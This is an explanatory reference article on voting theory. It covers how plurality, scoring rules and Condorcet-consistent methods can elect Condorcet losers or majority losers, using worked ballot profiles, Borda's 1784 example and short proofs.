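# How Voting Rules Elect Condorcet Losers and Majority Losers

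## What Condorcet losers and majority losers are

A Condorcet loser is a candidate who would lose a two-way vote against each other candidate. A majority loser, or absolute loser, is a candidate whom more than half the voters rank last. Few voting theorists would defend electing either kind of candidate, yet several common rules for filling a single post allow it.

In 1784 the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda criticized plurality voting, under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. As Doi and Nakamura (2026) recount in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, the winner in Borda's example would have lost to either of the two rivals in a two-way vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, made two-way comparisons the basis of a theory of elections in 1785, and the term "Condorcet loser" is named after him. The problem arises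 only with three or more candidates, because with two there is only one comparison to make and a majority vote settles it.

### Rankings, profiles and head-to-head contests

On a ranked ballot, a voter lists the candidates from best to worst. In the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* follows, a ranking orders every pair of candidates without ties and is transitive, meaning that a voter who places A above B and B above L also places A above L. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and four in 24.

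A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. Most rules depend only on how many people cast each kind of ballot, whoever they are, so it is usual to write a profile in groups. Take five voters and three candidates, A, B and L:

- 1 voter: A > B > L
- 2 voters: A > L > B
- 2 voters: B > L > A

A head-to-head contest compares two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other, ignoring any other candidates. The first three voters rank A above L and the last two rank L above A, so A beats L 3–2. B also beats L 3–2, because the first voter and the last two prefer B, while the second and third prefer L. A beats B 3–2, with the first three voters preferring A and the last two preferring B.

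These results fit in a table, which Kondratev and Nesterov (2019) call a tournament matrix in *Measuring majority power and veto power of voting rules*. Each cell gives the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's candidate.

| | above A | above B | above L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 3 |
| **L** | 2 | 2 | – |

When every ballot is complete, the two cells for a pair add up to the number of voters, so counting one cell gives the other. With m candidates there are m(m−1)/2 pairs to count, which means three for three candidates and six for four.

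A Condorcet loser is a candidate whose row contains only numbers below half the electorate. L's row has 2 and 2, out of five voters, so L is the Condorcet loser. A's row has 3 and 3, so A is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest. L is not a majority loser, because only one voter ranks L last and the other four rank L second. Two voters rank A last, and two rank B last.

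A Condorcet loser can also look quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia opens with a profile of 21 voters and four candidates, which reads as follows with the letters changed so that L is the loser:

- 3 voters: L > A > B > C
- 5 voters: L > B > A > C
- 7 voters: A > C > B > L
- 6 voters: B > A > C > L

L has the most first places, eight, but also 13 last places. L loses 8–13 to each rival, so L is both a Condorcet loser and a majority loser. C is not a Condorcet loser, even though nobody ranks C first and all 21 voters prefer A to C, because C beats L 13–8 and a Condorcet loser must lose to every rival. A Condorcet loser can be a divisive candidate with a committed minority, like this L, or a mild second choice who loses every contest narrowly, like L in the five-voter profile. Rules that count first places favour the divisive kind, while rules that reward having few last places favour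 the mild kind.

Other measures of weakness may identify different candidates. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, describe the Condorcet loser as the most common formal definition of a weakest candidate, but they also study other definitions, including the candidate with the most last places. In the five-voter profile, L has the fewest last places.

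### How the two kinds of loser are related

Every majority loser is a Condorcet loser. If more than half the voters rank candidate L last, those voters prefer every other candidate to L, so L loses every head-to-head contest.

The five-voter profile shows that the converse is false, although with two candidates the definitions coincide. With three candidates a Condorcet loser must still be last on at least one ballot: more than half the voters prefer A to L and more than half prefer B to L, so the two groups overlap, and anyone in the overlap ranks L last. A fourth candidate removes even that minimum:

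- 1 voter: A > B > L > C
- 1 voter: B > C > L > A
- 1 voter: C > A > L > B

Two of the three voters prefer A to L, two prefer B to L and two prefer C to L. L is therefore the Condorcet loser, even though no voter ranks L last.

An election has at most one Condorcet loser and at most one majority loser. If two candidates were both Condorcet losers, each would have to lose to the other in the same head-to-head contest. If two candidates were both majority losers, each would be ranked last on more than half the ballots, which is impossible because each ballot has only one last place.

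There may also be none. The textbook chapter *Back into the Ring* uses the smallest example, which goes back in substance to Condorcet:

- 1 voter: A > B > C
- 1 voter: B > C > A
- 1 voter: C > A > B

A beats B 2–1, B beats C 2–1, and C beats A 2–1. The majority preferences form what voting theorists call a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Every candidate wins one contest and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner and no Condorcet loser. Without a Condorcet loser there can be no majority loser, and each candidate is last on only one of the three ballots.

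An election can have a Condorcet loser or a majority loser even when its top candidates form a cycle. If the same three voters all rank a fourth candidate, L, last, then L is a majority loser, while A, B and C still beat one another in a circle.

### The two criteria

The Condorcet loser criterion requires that a voting rule never elect a Condorcet loser. The majority loser criterion requires that it never elect a majority loser. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, gives the first an exact form. Let the margin of y over x be the number of voters who rank y above x minus the number who rank x above y, and let F(P) be the set of winners that a rule F selects from a profile P. The rule meets the criterion if, for every profile P with at least two candidates and every candidate x in it:

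if Margin(y, x) > 0 for every other candidate y, then x is not in F(P).

Every majority loser is a Condorcet loser, so any rule that meets the Condorcet loser criterion also meets the majority loser criterion. A rule that can elect a majority loser therefore fails both criteria.

A rule that never elects a majority loser can still elect a Condorcet loser. Inverse plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, is one such rule. With n voters and m candidates, the average number of last places is n/m, so a candidate with more than that cannot win. A majority loser has more than n/2 last places and so never wins. Kondratev and Nesterov prove that the threshold of 1/m of the voters cannot be lowered. With three candidates, this means that any group larger than a third of the electorate can block the candidate it ranks last, and no lower threshold guarantees this. But in the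 five-voter profile, A and B each have two last places and L has one, so inverse plurality elects L, the Condorcet loser, even though three of the five voters rank A first.

A Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but it can still elect a Condorcet loser or a majority loser when there isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a simple example, Condorcet's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares all the candidates tied. In the cycle of A, B and C with L in last place on every ballot, there is no Condorcet winner, so all four candidates tie for victory, including L, which is both a Condorcet loser and a majority loser. More refined Condorcet-consistent rules fail the two loser criteria too, among them minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest.

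With three candidates and no pairwise ties, a Condorcet-consistent rule cannot elect a Condorcet loser. If L loses to both A and B, whichever of A and B beats the other has won both of its contests and is the Condorcet winner, so the rule elects that candidate.

Neither loser criterion implies Condorcet consistency. Holliday notes that the Borda count, which awards points in equal steps from the bottom of each ballot to the top, meets the Condorcet loser criterion but sometimes does not elect the Condorcet winner. The majority criterion, which requires a rule to elect any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, does not prevent the election of either kind of loser. Plurality voting satisfies this criterion but can still elect a majority loser.

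The loser criteria restrict a voting rule less than the Condorcet winner criterion does. When a Condorcet winner exists, the winner criterion requires the rule to elect that candidate, whereas a loser criterion only rules out one candidate.

### What counts as a failure

Each criterion covers every possible profile, so one counterexample is enough to show that a rule fails it. For each rule that gives points for positions on the ballot, Doi and Nakamura define the set of all profiles at which a Condorcet loser is among the winners. The rule meets the Condorcet loser criterion if that set is empty and fails otherwise. It fails whether it goes wrong in one election out of a billion or one out of twenty.

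Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, lists the election of an absolute loser among the "cardinal sins" that should disqualify a rule however rarely they occur. Electing a Condorcet loser is not on the list by itself, although Felsenthal later rejects two rules because they can elect "an absolute or a Condorcet loser". The distinction makes some sense, because when a majority loser wins, the same majority of voters prefers every other alternative to the winner. When a Condorcet loser that is not a majority loser wins, a majority still prefers each rival to the winner, but these may be different majorities. In the five-voter profile, only one voter belongs to both. Felsenthal grants that such rankings of severity are largely subjective.

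A tie in a head-to-head contest does not count as a defeat, so a candidate who loses to A and ties with B is not a Condorcet loser. Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, show a problem with the looser definition, under which a "weak" Condorcet loser loses to or ties with every rival. If one voter ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, both candidates are weak Condorcet losers as well as weak Condorcet winners, and a rule that had to avoid weak losers could elect nobody. The same problem arises with any even number of voters when half of them hold one ranking and the other half its exact reverse. Barberà and Bossert propose a middle category for candidates who lose at least one contest and win none, but the usual criterion concerns only those who lose every contest. With an odd number of voters and complete rankings, no head-to-head contest can end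 in a tie.

The other kind of tie occurs in the final result, when a rule names several winners and leaves the choice among them to a lottery or a chairman's vote. Holliday, like Doi and Nakamura, treats a rule as failing if a Condorcet loser is among the winners, even if it ties with others. The four-way tie under Condorcet's rule therefore counts against that rule.

### Preferences and ballots

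Both definitions refer to voters' full rankings, which many elections never collect. *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller 1997) gives two 100-voter profiles that show why this matters. In the first, 46 voters hold L > A > B, 20 hold A > B > L, and 34 hold B > A > L. L loses 46–54 to both rivals, and the 54 voters who oppose L all rank L last, so L is a majority loser. In the second profile, the only change is that the 34 voters hold B > L > A. L now beats A 80–20 but still loses to B 46–54, and A beats B 66–34, so there is a cycle and no Condorcet loser. On a plurality ballot, where each voter marks only a first choice, both profiles give L 46 votes, B 34 and A 20, so whether L, the winner, was a Condorcet loser cannot be determined from plurality returns alone.

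Approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, also don't record full rankings. A voter with the ranking A > B > L might honestly mark A alone or both A and B. To test a rule that uses such ballots against the criteria, theorists start with voters' rankings and ask which ballots those voters could cast. They commonly assume sincere voting, meaning that each ballot reflects the voter's real opinion. Voters who misreport their preferences for tactical advantage can make a candidate falsely appear to be a Condorcet loser or conceal a real one.

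Ranked ballots may be incomplete. McCune and Wilson point out that with three candidates, a ballot reading A > B is equivalent to a full ranking, since the third candidate can only be last. A ballot that lists only A, known as a bullet vote, leaves it unclear which of the other two is last, so McCune and Wilson count last places only where ballots are complete.

Leaving candidates off a ballot can change head-to-head results. Suppose that in the five-voter profile, the voter who ranks A > B > L lists only A. Of the ballots that compare B with L, two now favour B and two favour L. B no longer beats L, so there is no Condorcet loser on the ballots cast, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

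## Plurality voting: how a divided majority elects its last choice

Felsenthal calls plurality voting, or first past the post, the most common procedure for electing a single candidate, and gives elections to the British House of Commons and the US House of Representatives as examples. Even if voters have a full ranking of the candidates in mind, a plurality count uses only their first choices.

A majority loser can win a plurality vote when the voters who rank it last split their votes among other candidates. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank candidate L first and the other 60 rank L last. If 35 of the 60 vote for A and 25 vote for B, L wins with 40 votes. All 60 prefer both A and B to L, but they can't express this on a ballot with room for only one name. If either A or B withdrew, all 60 would vote for the one who remained, and L would lose 60–40.

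L can win even if the opposition splits unevenly. With 45 first-place votes, for example, L wins if the other 55 voters divide 44–11. The larger the opposed majority, the more evenly it must split. With 34 first-place votes, L wins outright only if the other 66 voters divide 33–33. With 33, L cannot win, because one of the two rivals must receive at least 34 of the remaining 67 votes.

### Borda's 21 voters

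Borda's memoir, *On elections by ballot*, appeared in 1784 in the French Royal Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781. According to a note in it, he had presented the same ideas to the Academy on 16 June 1770. Borda set out to refute the general opinion that the candidate with the most votes is the one the voters prefer to all the others. As far as he knew, nobody had ever objected to this opinion. He accepted it for two candidates but denied it for any larger number.

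Borda's example has 21 voters and three candidates, A, B and L. Eight voters rank L first. The other 13 rank L last, but seven of them put A first and six put B first. L wins the plurality vote with eight votes, although L would lose 8–13 to either A or B head-to-head.

Borda attributed the result to A and B sharing the 13 votes almost equally. The memoir compares them to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and are then "vanquished by a third more feeble than each of them". L had only eight votes, so it would not have won outright if A or B had received eight or more of the 13.

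Borda blamed the form of the ballot. A voter who names A ranks A above every other candidate but doesn't indicate whether B is a close second or the worst of all. He therefore wanted voters to rank all the candidates, and proposed the points system now called the Borda count.

None of this depends on how L's eight supporters rank A and B. The memoir does not specify their rankings at first, but it later lists all 21 ballots. A summary that the Academy printed in the same volume divides the eight differently, and the recent restatement by Doi and Nakamura differs from both. The three versions are shown below, with the candidates' letters changed to match.

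| | Memoir (1784) | Academy's summary (1784) | Restatement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L > A > B | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| L > B > A | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| A > B > L | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B > A > L | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **A against B** | 8–13 | 7–14 | 15–6 |

L wins the plurality count and loses both head-to-head contests in every version, but the versions differ in who ought to have won. In the memoir and the summary, B beats A and is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest votes. In the restatement, A beats B and is the Condorcet winner. A beats B if at least four of L's eight supporters rank A above B, and B beats A otherwise. The plurality count is 8 for L, 7 for A and 6 for B in all these cases.

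Borda described B as the voters' real first choice, but he did so because of B's points total. Barnett observes in *The French Connection* that Borda never commented on B's head-to-head wins over both of the others.

### The strong and strict forms of the paradox

The versions of Borda's example illustrate two different failures, which Bruns, Ichim and Söger define in *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (2017). The strong Borda paradox occurs when the Condorcet loser wins the plurality vote. The strict Borda paradox occurs when the head-to-head contests rank all the candidates without a cycle and the plurality vote ranks them in the exact reverse order.

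Every strict paradox is also a strong one, because the Condorcet loser is last in the majority order and a complete reversal puts that candidate first. The ballots in Borda's memoir produce the strict form, with a majority order of B, A, L and a plurality order of L, A, B. Doi and Nakamura's version produces only the strong form, because A finishes ahead of B in both orders.

Bruns and colleagues judge that Borda was mainly concerned with the strong form. This is also the form that matters for the Condorcet loser criterion, which concerns only the winner. Felsenthal uses "Borda paradox" for the election of a Condorcet loser under any voting rule, while *Minimal voting paradoxes* (Brandt, Matthäus and Saile, 2022) reserves "Borda's paradox" for plurality.

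### The smallest elections in which it happens

Borda's example is three times as large as it needs to be. With three candidates, seven voters are enough for L to win outright:

- 3 voters: L > A > B
- 2 voters: A > B > L
- 2 voters: B > A > L

L wins with three first places, against two each for A and B. The last four voters all rank L last, which makes L a majority loser. L also loses to both A and B 3–4, so it is a Condorcet loser too. A beats B 5–2, because L's three supporters and the two voters who put A first all prefer A to B. A is therefore the Condorcet winner.

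Brandt and colleagues found the minimum of seven by computer, but a short counting argument also proves it. Let n be the number of voters and k the number who rank L first.

1. If L wins outright, each of the two rivals has at most k − 1 first places. The total number of voters is then at most k + 2(k − 1), so n ≤ 3k − 2.
2. The k voters who rank L first prefer L to A. If L loses to A, these voters must be fewer than half of the electorate, so n ≥ 2k + 1.
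3. Both conditions can hold only if 2k + 1 ≤ 3k − 2, which means that k is at least 3. Since n ≥ 2k + 1, n is then at least 7.

By the same inequalities, the failure is impossible with eight voters, because there can be at most seven voters if k is 3 and there must be at least nine if k is 4. It is possible with any number of voters from nine up.

These figures are for outright wins. If L only has to tie for first place, three voters are enough. With one voter for each of the rankings L > A > B, A > B > L and B > A > L, every candidate gets one vote, although L loses 1–2 to both rivals. A tied win also counts as a failure, so this profile shows that plurality can fail.

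A complete reversal takes more voters. Weber (2002), in *How many voters are needed for paradoxes?*, used integer programming, a method of finding the smallest whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, to show that the strict form needs nine voters when there are three candidates. One such profile is:

- 4 voters: L > B > A
- 3 voters: A > B > L
- 2 voters: B > A > L

The plurality order is L, A, B, with four, three and two votes. Head to head, B beats A 6–3 and L 5–4, and A beats L 5–4, so the majority order is the reverse, B, A, L. A small change to the argument for seven voters shows that a full reversal needs at least nine. The two rivals can no longer tie, so they have at most k − 1 and k − 2 first places, and n is at most 3k − 3. Since n ≥ 2k + 1, k must be at least 4 and n at least 9.

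In all the examples so far, L is a majority loser. Plurality can also elect a Condorcet loser who is not one, if some supporters of A and B rank L second. With three candidates and an outright win, this takes at least 13 voters:

- 5 voters: L > A > B
- 3 voters: A > B > L
- 1 voter: A > L > B
- 3 voters: B > A > L
- 1 voter: B > L > A

L wins with five of the 13 votes, against four for each rival. L loses 6–7 to each rival head to head, but only six voters rank L last, so L is a Condorcet loser but not a majority loser. In smaller electorates, L's first-place votes bring L so close to half that support from one rival's voter would prevent a defeat by the other rival. For L to lose to both, every voter who doesn't rank L first must rank L last, which makes L a majority loser.

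A fourth candidate makes the failure easier to produce, because the opposition can split three ways. Five voters are then enough:

- 2 voters: L > A > B > C
- 1 voter: A > B > C > L
- 1 voter: B > C > A > L
- 1 voter: C > A > B > L

L has two first places and each of its three rivals has one. The three voters who put a rival first all rank L last, so L is a majority loser and loses all three head-to-head contests 2–3. This cannot happen with fewer than five voters, however many candidates run. Brandt and colleagues point out that with two, three or four voters, an outright plurality winner must have at least two first places. At least half the electorate then ranks the winner first, so the winner cannot lose a head-to-head contest.

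Adding a fourth candidate does not lower the minimum for the strict form, which Bruns and colleagues calculate is still nine voters. If L had only three first places, the three rivals would need different, smaller totals, at most two, one and zero. The election would then have at most six voters, but L needs at least seven to lose with three first places.

### How large a majority plurality can overrule

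In the seven-voter profile, 57% of the voters rank L last. Larger majorities can also fail to stop L. For each rule, Kondratev and Nesterov find the smallest share of the electorate above which a group can always block the candidate its members all rank last, even if they disagree about the other candidates. A rule meets the majority loser criterion if this threshold is one half or lower. Plurality's threshold with m candidates is (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and three quarters with four.

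Suppose that more than (m − 1)/m of the n voters rank L last. Each of these voters ranks one of the m − 1 rivals first, so the rivals together have more than n(m − 1)/m first places. They therefore average more than n/m each, and at least one rival has more than n/m. Fewer than n/m voters remain who could rank L first, so that rival has more votes than L, and L cannot win.

To show that no lower threshold would do, Kondratev and Nesterov use an election with m voters in which every candidate has one first place and all the voters except L's supporter rank L last. The opponents of L make up exactly (m − 1)/m of the electorate, and L ties for victory. An outright win requires only a slightly smaller opposition. Give each rival t first places and L one more, t + 1, and let every voter who does not rank L first rank L last. L wins by one vote against an opposed share of

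(m − 1)t / (mt + 1),

which approaches (m − 1)/m as t grows. With about a hundred voters, it is already close:

| Candidates | Votes for L | Votes for each rival | Voters ranking L last | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 33 | 66 of 100 (66.0%) | 66.7% |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | 75 of 101 (74.3%) | 75% |
| 5 | 21 | 20 | 80 of 101 (79.2%) | 80% |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 90 of 101 (89.1%) | 90% |

As the number of candidates grows, the threshold approaches 100%, so no fixed share of the electorate below 100% is always enough to block a candidate under plurality. These are worst cases rather than typical outcomes, and they require the opposition to split almost perfectly evenly.

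Even so, among the eleven rules that Kondratev and Nesterov compare for three-candidate elections, plurality is the only one under which a group of more than half the voters may be unable to block its last choice.

At the end of his memoir, Borda asked how many first places a plurality winner needs to be certain of also winning on points. The answer is more than the same fraction, (m − 1)/m, of the voters, which is two thirds when there are three candidates. When there are at least as many candidates as voters, the vote must be unanimous, and Borda remarked that this would justify the way a northern nation elected its king. The Academy's summary identifies the nation as Poland. Half of the first places is enough to ensure that the winner is not a Condorcet loser, because a candidate with at least half cannot lose any head-to-head contest.

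A majority can therefore protect itself under plurality by uniting behind one candidate before the vote. Kondratev and Nesterov apply this to a party with majority support and two possible nominees. If 60% of the voters prefer both nominees to everyone else, the party wins if either one runs alone. If both run, they may receive 30% each and lose to an opponent with 40%. The party can be sure that one of its two nominees will win, however their votes divide, only if more than two thirds of the voters support it. With less support, it has a reason to hold a primary and run only one candidate.

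## Scoring rules: why only the Borda count is safe

Plurality voting and the Borda count are both scoring rules. A scoring rule gives each place on the ballot a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A higher place never earns less than a lower one, and first place earns more than last. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Many other scoring rules, though not plurality, never elect a majority loser.

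Only the relative sizes of the steps between places matter. Adding the same number to every score raises all the candidates' totals equally, because every voter places every candidate once. Multiplying every score by the same positive number stretches all the totals in proportion. Any scoring rule can therefore be rescaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. With three candidates this leaves one number to choose, the value s of second place:

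- s = 0 is plurality.
- s = 1/2 is the Borda count.
- s = 1 is anti-plurality, another name for inverse plurality, which gives a point for every place except the last.

Values in between are also possible. The Dowdall rule, one of several compared in Heckelman's *Characterizing plurality using the majoritarian condition* (2020), gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. With three candidates, subtracting 1/3 from each score and dividing by 2/3 gives 1, 1/4 and 0, so s = 1/4.

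### Why the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser

The proof is easiest with Borda's whole-number scores, which run from m − 1 for first place down to 0 for last. On a single ballot, a candidate then earns one point for each rival the voter ranks lower. Each point in a candidate's total therefore stands for one voter who prefers that candidate to one rival. Summed over all ballots, the Borda score equals the candidate's total votes in all its head-to-head contests, which is the row total in the tournament matrix. The rest takes three steps:

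1. Each ballot carries 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 points. With n voters and m candidates, the average score is n(m − 1)/2.
2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its score is below n(m − 1)/2.
3. If one candidate is below the average, another must be above it. The Condorcet loser therefore cannot win or even tie for first place.

In Borda's election with 21 voters, the average Borda score is 21 points. L gets eight votes against each of its two rivals, so it has 16 points however its eight supporters rank the other two. On the ballots in Borda's memoir, A has 21 points and B has 26.

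The same argument shows that a Condorcet winner always scores above the average and so never finishes last, a fact that some elimination rules exploit. It does not show that the Condorcet winner comes first or that the Condorcet loser comes last. According to Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, a Condorcet loser can finish as high as second in the Borda order. Five voters are enough:

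- 3 voters: A > B > L
- 2 voters: L > A > B

A has 8 points, L has 4 and B has 3. L loses to both rivals 2–3 and is even a majority loser, but B has fewer points because it loses to A 5–0. A club that used these totals to fill two posts would give the second to L.

### Why unequal steps let the loser win

Two opposite ballots, A > B > L and L > B > A, cancel out in every head-to-head contest, since each candidate in each pair gets one vote. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, the two ballots together give A and L one point each and B 2s points. The Borda count sets s at 1/2, so all three candidates get one point and the ballots cancel out in the scores as well. A lower s favours A and L, while a higher one favours B. Nurmi, in *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications*, reports a result by the mathematician Donald Saari that the Borda count is the only scoring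 rule whose outcome such pairs never change.

This gives a way to elect a Condorcet loser under any three-candidate scoring rule except the Borda count. With one ballot A > B > L and one ballot B > A > L, L loses both contests 0–2 and trails each rival by 1 + s points. Adding opposite pairs whose scores favour L shrinks its deficit in points until it becomes a lead, but L still loses both contests by two votes.

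When s is below 1/2, L should be at the ends of the added ballots. Add k sets of four ballots, each containing L > A > B, L > B > A and their opposites. A set gives L two points and each rival 1 + 2s, which reduces L's deficit by 1 − 2s. L wins once k(1 − 2s) exceeds 1 + s. For s = 0.4, this means that k must be more than 7, and k = 8 gives the following election:

- 8 voters: L > A > B
- 8 voters: L > B > A
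- 9 voters: A > B > L
- 9 voters: B > A > L

L loses to each rival 16–18, and 18 of the 34 voters rank L last. But L wins with 16 points from its 16 first places. Each rival has nine first places and 17 second places, worth 9 + 17 × 0.4 = 15.8 points.

When s is above 1/2, L should be in the middle. Add k pairs consisting of A > L > B and B > L > A. Each pair gives L 2s points and each rival one point, so L wins once k(2s − 1) exceeds 1 + s. For s = 0.6, k must be more than 8, and k = 9 gives:

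- 9 voters: A > L > B
- 9 voters: B > L > A
- 1 voter: A > B > L
- 1 voter: B > A > L

L loses to each rival 9–11 but wins the election, because its 18 second places earn 10.8 points, while each rival earns 10.6 from ten first places and one second place. This time only two voters rank L last, and none ranks L first.

The recipe works for every s except 1/2. It needs more voters as s approaches 1/2, because each added set or pair then helps L less. It takes 302 voters at s = 0.49 and 154 at s = 0.51.

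When s is close to 0 or 1, fewer voters are enough to elect a Condorcet loser. The five-voter profile from the start of this reference has one voter with A > B > L, two with A > L > B and two with B > L > A. L gets 4s points, A gets 3 and B gets 2 + s, so L wins outright whenever s is above 3/4. Under anti-plurality (s = 1), L has 4 points and A and B have 3 each. Under the Borda count (s = 1/2), L has 2 points and finishes last.

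Thus only rules with s below 1/2 can elect a divisive Condorcet loser, and only rules with s above 1/2 can elect a mild one.

### More than three candidates

The Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Merlin credits this general theorem to J. H. Smith (1973) and to Fishburn and Gehrlein, in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (1976). They also proved that only Borda's scores make a candidate's total equal the votes it wins across all head-to-head contests in every profile.

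The result for three candidates extends to larger elections one candidate at a time. A rule for m candidates has m − 1 steps between neighbouring places, and only the Borda count makes them all equal. If a four-candidate rule has unequal steps, its middle step must differ from the top step or the bottom step, since otherwise all three would be equal. So at least one of the two outer steps can be left out to leave two unequal steps.

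If the two upper steps are unequal, the top three places work like an unsafe three-candidate rule. There is then a profile of A, B and L in which L is the Condorcet loser and has the most points. A construction by Doi and Nakamura turns this into a failure with four candidates:

1. Put the new candidate, C, last on every ballot. L still has more points than A and B and still loses to both head-to-head, but L beats C.
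2. Add three blocks of ballots, each as large as the first. C is third in one block, second in the next and first in the last. Within each block, A, B and L appear in all six possible orders equally often, so the blocks change neither the margins nor the point gaps among these three.
3. C now has each of the four places equally often. It therefore ties with L head-to-head and has exactly the average score. L has more points than A and B, so L must be above the average and ahead of C.
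4. Add one ballot reading C > B > A > L. L now loses to C too. If the earlier ballots are repeated often enough, this one ballot cannot cancel L's lead in points.

If the two upper steps are equal, the two lower steps are unequal, and the same construction works with C placed first in the opening block instead of last. Repeating the argument extends the result to five candidates, then six, and so on.

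Particular rules often fail in much smaller elections. Under positive/negative voting, which Heckelman also examines, a candidate gains a point for each first place and loses a point for each last place. With three candidates this is the Borda count on a different scale, but with four the rescaled scores are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and seven voters can elect a Condorcet loser:

- 2 voters: A > B > L > C
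- 2 voters: B > C > L > A
- 2 voters: C > A > L > B
- 1 voter: L > A > B > C

L has one first place and no last places, for a total of 1. A and B each have two first places and two last places, for a total of 0, and C has a total of −1. L wins, although it loses 3–4 to every rival. With Borda's scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, L finishes last with 9 points, against 12 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C.

For some sizes of electorate, other scoring rules are as safe as the Borda count. Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, show that with three candidates and six voters, every scoring rule meets the criterion. This holds if only outright wins count as failures. With six voters, L loses each pairwise contest by 2–4 or worse, so its best possible records are two first places, one first and two second places, or four second places. These are worth 2, 1 + 2s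 and 4s points, and none exceeds the average score of 2 + 2s for any s from 0 to 1. L can still tie for first place under plurality or anti-plurality, which counts as a failure on the stricter reading. Okamoto and Sakai also prove that for every scoring rule other than Borda's, there is a number of voters above which the rule can fail in electorates of every size.

### The weaker condition for majority losers

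Excluding majority losers requires a much weaker condition than equal steps between scores. In *Scoring rules and social choice properties*, Llamazares and Peña prove that a scoring rule excludes them if and only if its scores, scaled to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, add up to at least m/2. This means the m − 2 middle scores must average at least 1/2, so with three candidates, s must be at least 1/2.

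To see why this is enough, let S be the sum of the scores on one ballot. If more than half of the n voters rank L last, L gets nothing from them and at most one point from each of the others, so L has fewer than n/2 points. The m candidates average nS/m points. If S is at least m/2, this average is at least n/2, so some rival has more points than L.

If S is less than m/2, a majority loser can win by combining as many first places as possible with rivals who share their points evenly. Llamazares and Peña build such an election as follows:

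1. Arrange the m − 1 rivals in a circle and write down the m − 1 rankings that start at each rival in turn.
2. Make r ballots from each ranking with L added at the top, and r with L added at the bottom. L has (m − 1)r points and each rival has r(2S − 1).
3. Remove one ballot that has L at the top. More than half of the remaining voters now rank L last, and L has (m − 1)r − 1 points. No rival has more than r(2S − 1).

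L wins outright if r(m − 2S) > 1, which is true for any large enough r because m − 2S is positive. For plurality with three candidates, S = 1, so r = 2 is enough. The resulting election has seven voters and splits 3–2–2, which matches the smallest plurality failure in the previous section.

Under this condition, a rule that lets each voter give one point to each of k candidates is safe from majority losers when k is at least half the number of candidates, because the scores add up to k. With six candidates, each voter would have to support at least three. Llamazares and Peña also show that a scoring rule is safe from majority losers if reversing every ballot always reverses the final order. The scores of such a rule are symmetrical around one half, so the middle scores average exactly one half. Both the Borda count and positive/negative voting have this symmetry, but the seven-voter example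 shows that it doesn't protect against Condorcet losers in general.

Llamazares and Peña list several well-known scoring systems that do not meet the condition: those of the Eurovision Song Contest, football's Ballon d'Or and the Formula One championship, where races take the place of voters. In the 2013 Formula One season, the scores for all positions added up to 4.04 times the score for a win, but with 22 drivers the condition required at least 11 times. A driver who won nine of the 19 races, at 25 points each, and finished last in the other ten would have 225 points. The other 21 drivers would share 1,694 points, or about 81 each on average, so the driver who was last in most of the races could easily become champion. However, the condition covers the worst case, and such a season would be very strange.

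### No scoring rule protects majorities at both ends

In *Scoring rules cannot respect majority in choice and elimination simultaneously*, Sanver (2002) proved that with three or more candidates, no scoring rule meets both the majority criterion and the majority loser criterion. The majority criterion requires a rule to elect any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Woeginger (2003) returned to the problem in *A note on scoring rules that respect majority in choice and elimination*.

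For rules with fixed scores, the theorem follows from two facts. First, plurality is the only scoring rule that meets the majority criterion, a result Merlin credits to Dominique Lepelley (1992). To see why, suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place s points, where s is positive, and last place 0. Let t + 1 voters rank A first and B second, and let t voters rank B first and A last. A has a majority of first places and t + 1 points, but B has t + s(t + 1) points and wins once s(t + 1) is greater than 1. A rule that protects A in electorates of every size must therefore give nothing for second place, and so nothing for any lower place. Second, Llamazares and Peña's condition for safety from majority losers requires the middle scores to average at least one half, and plurality fails it because its middle scores are all zero.

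Sanver's theorem also covers rules whose scores depend on the number of voters. This matters because the majority criterion is easier to meet in small groups, as Heckelman shows by calculating how large a group can be before various rules violate it. With five voters and three candidates, for instance, any s strictly between 0 and 1/3 meets both criteria. But two elections with seven voters show that, for three candidates, lowering s as the electorate grows cannot avoid the conflict between the criteria.

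| First election | Second election |
|---|---|
| 4 voters: A > B > L | 2 voters: L > A > B |
| 3 voters: B > L > A | 1 voter: L > B > A |
| | 2 voters: A > B > L |
| | 2 voters: B > A > L |

In the first election, four of the seven voters rank A first. A has 4 points and B has 3 + 4s, so A is the sole winner only if s is less than 1/4. In the second, four of the seven voters rank L last. L has 3 points, A has 2 + 4s and B has 2 + 3s, so L loses only if s is greater than 1/4. No value of s meets both conditions, and at exactly 1/4, the Dowdall value, both elections end in ties.

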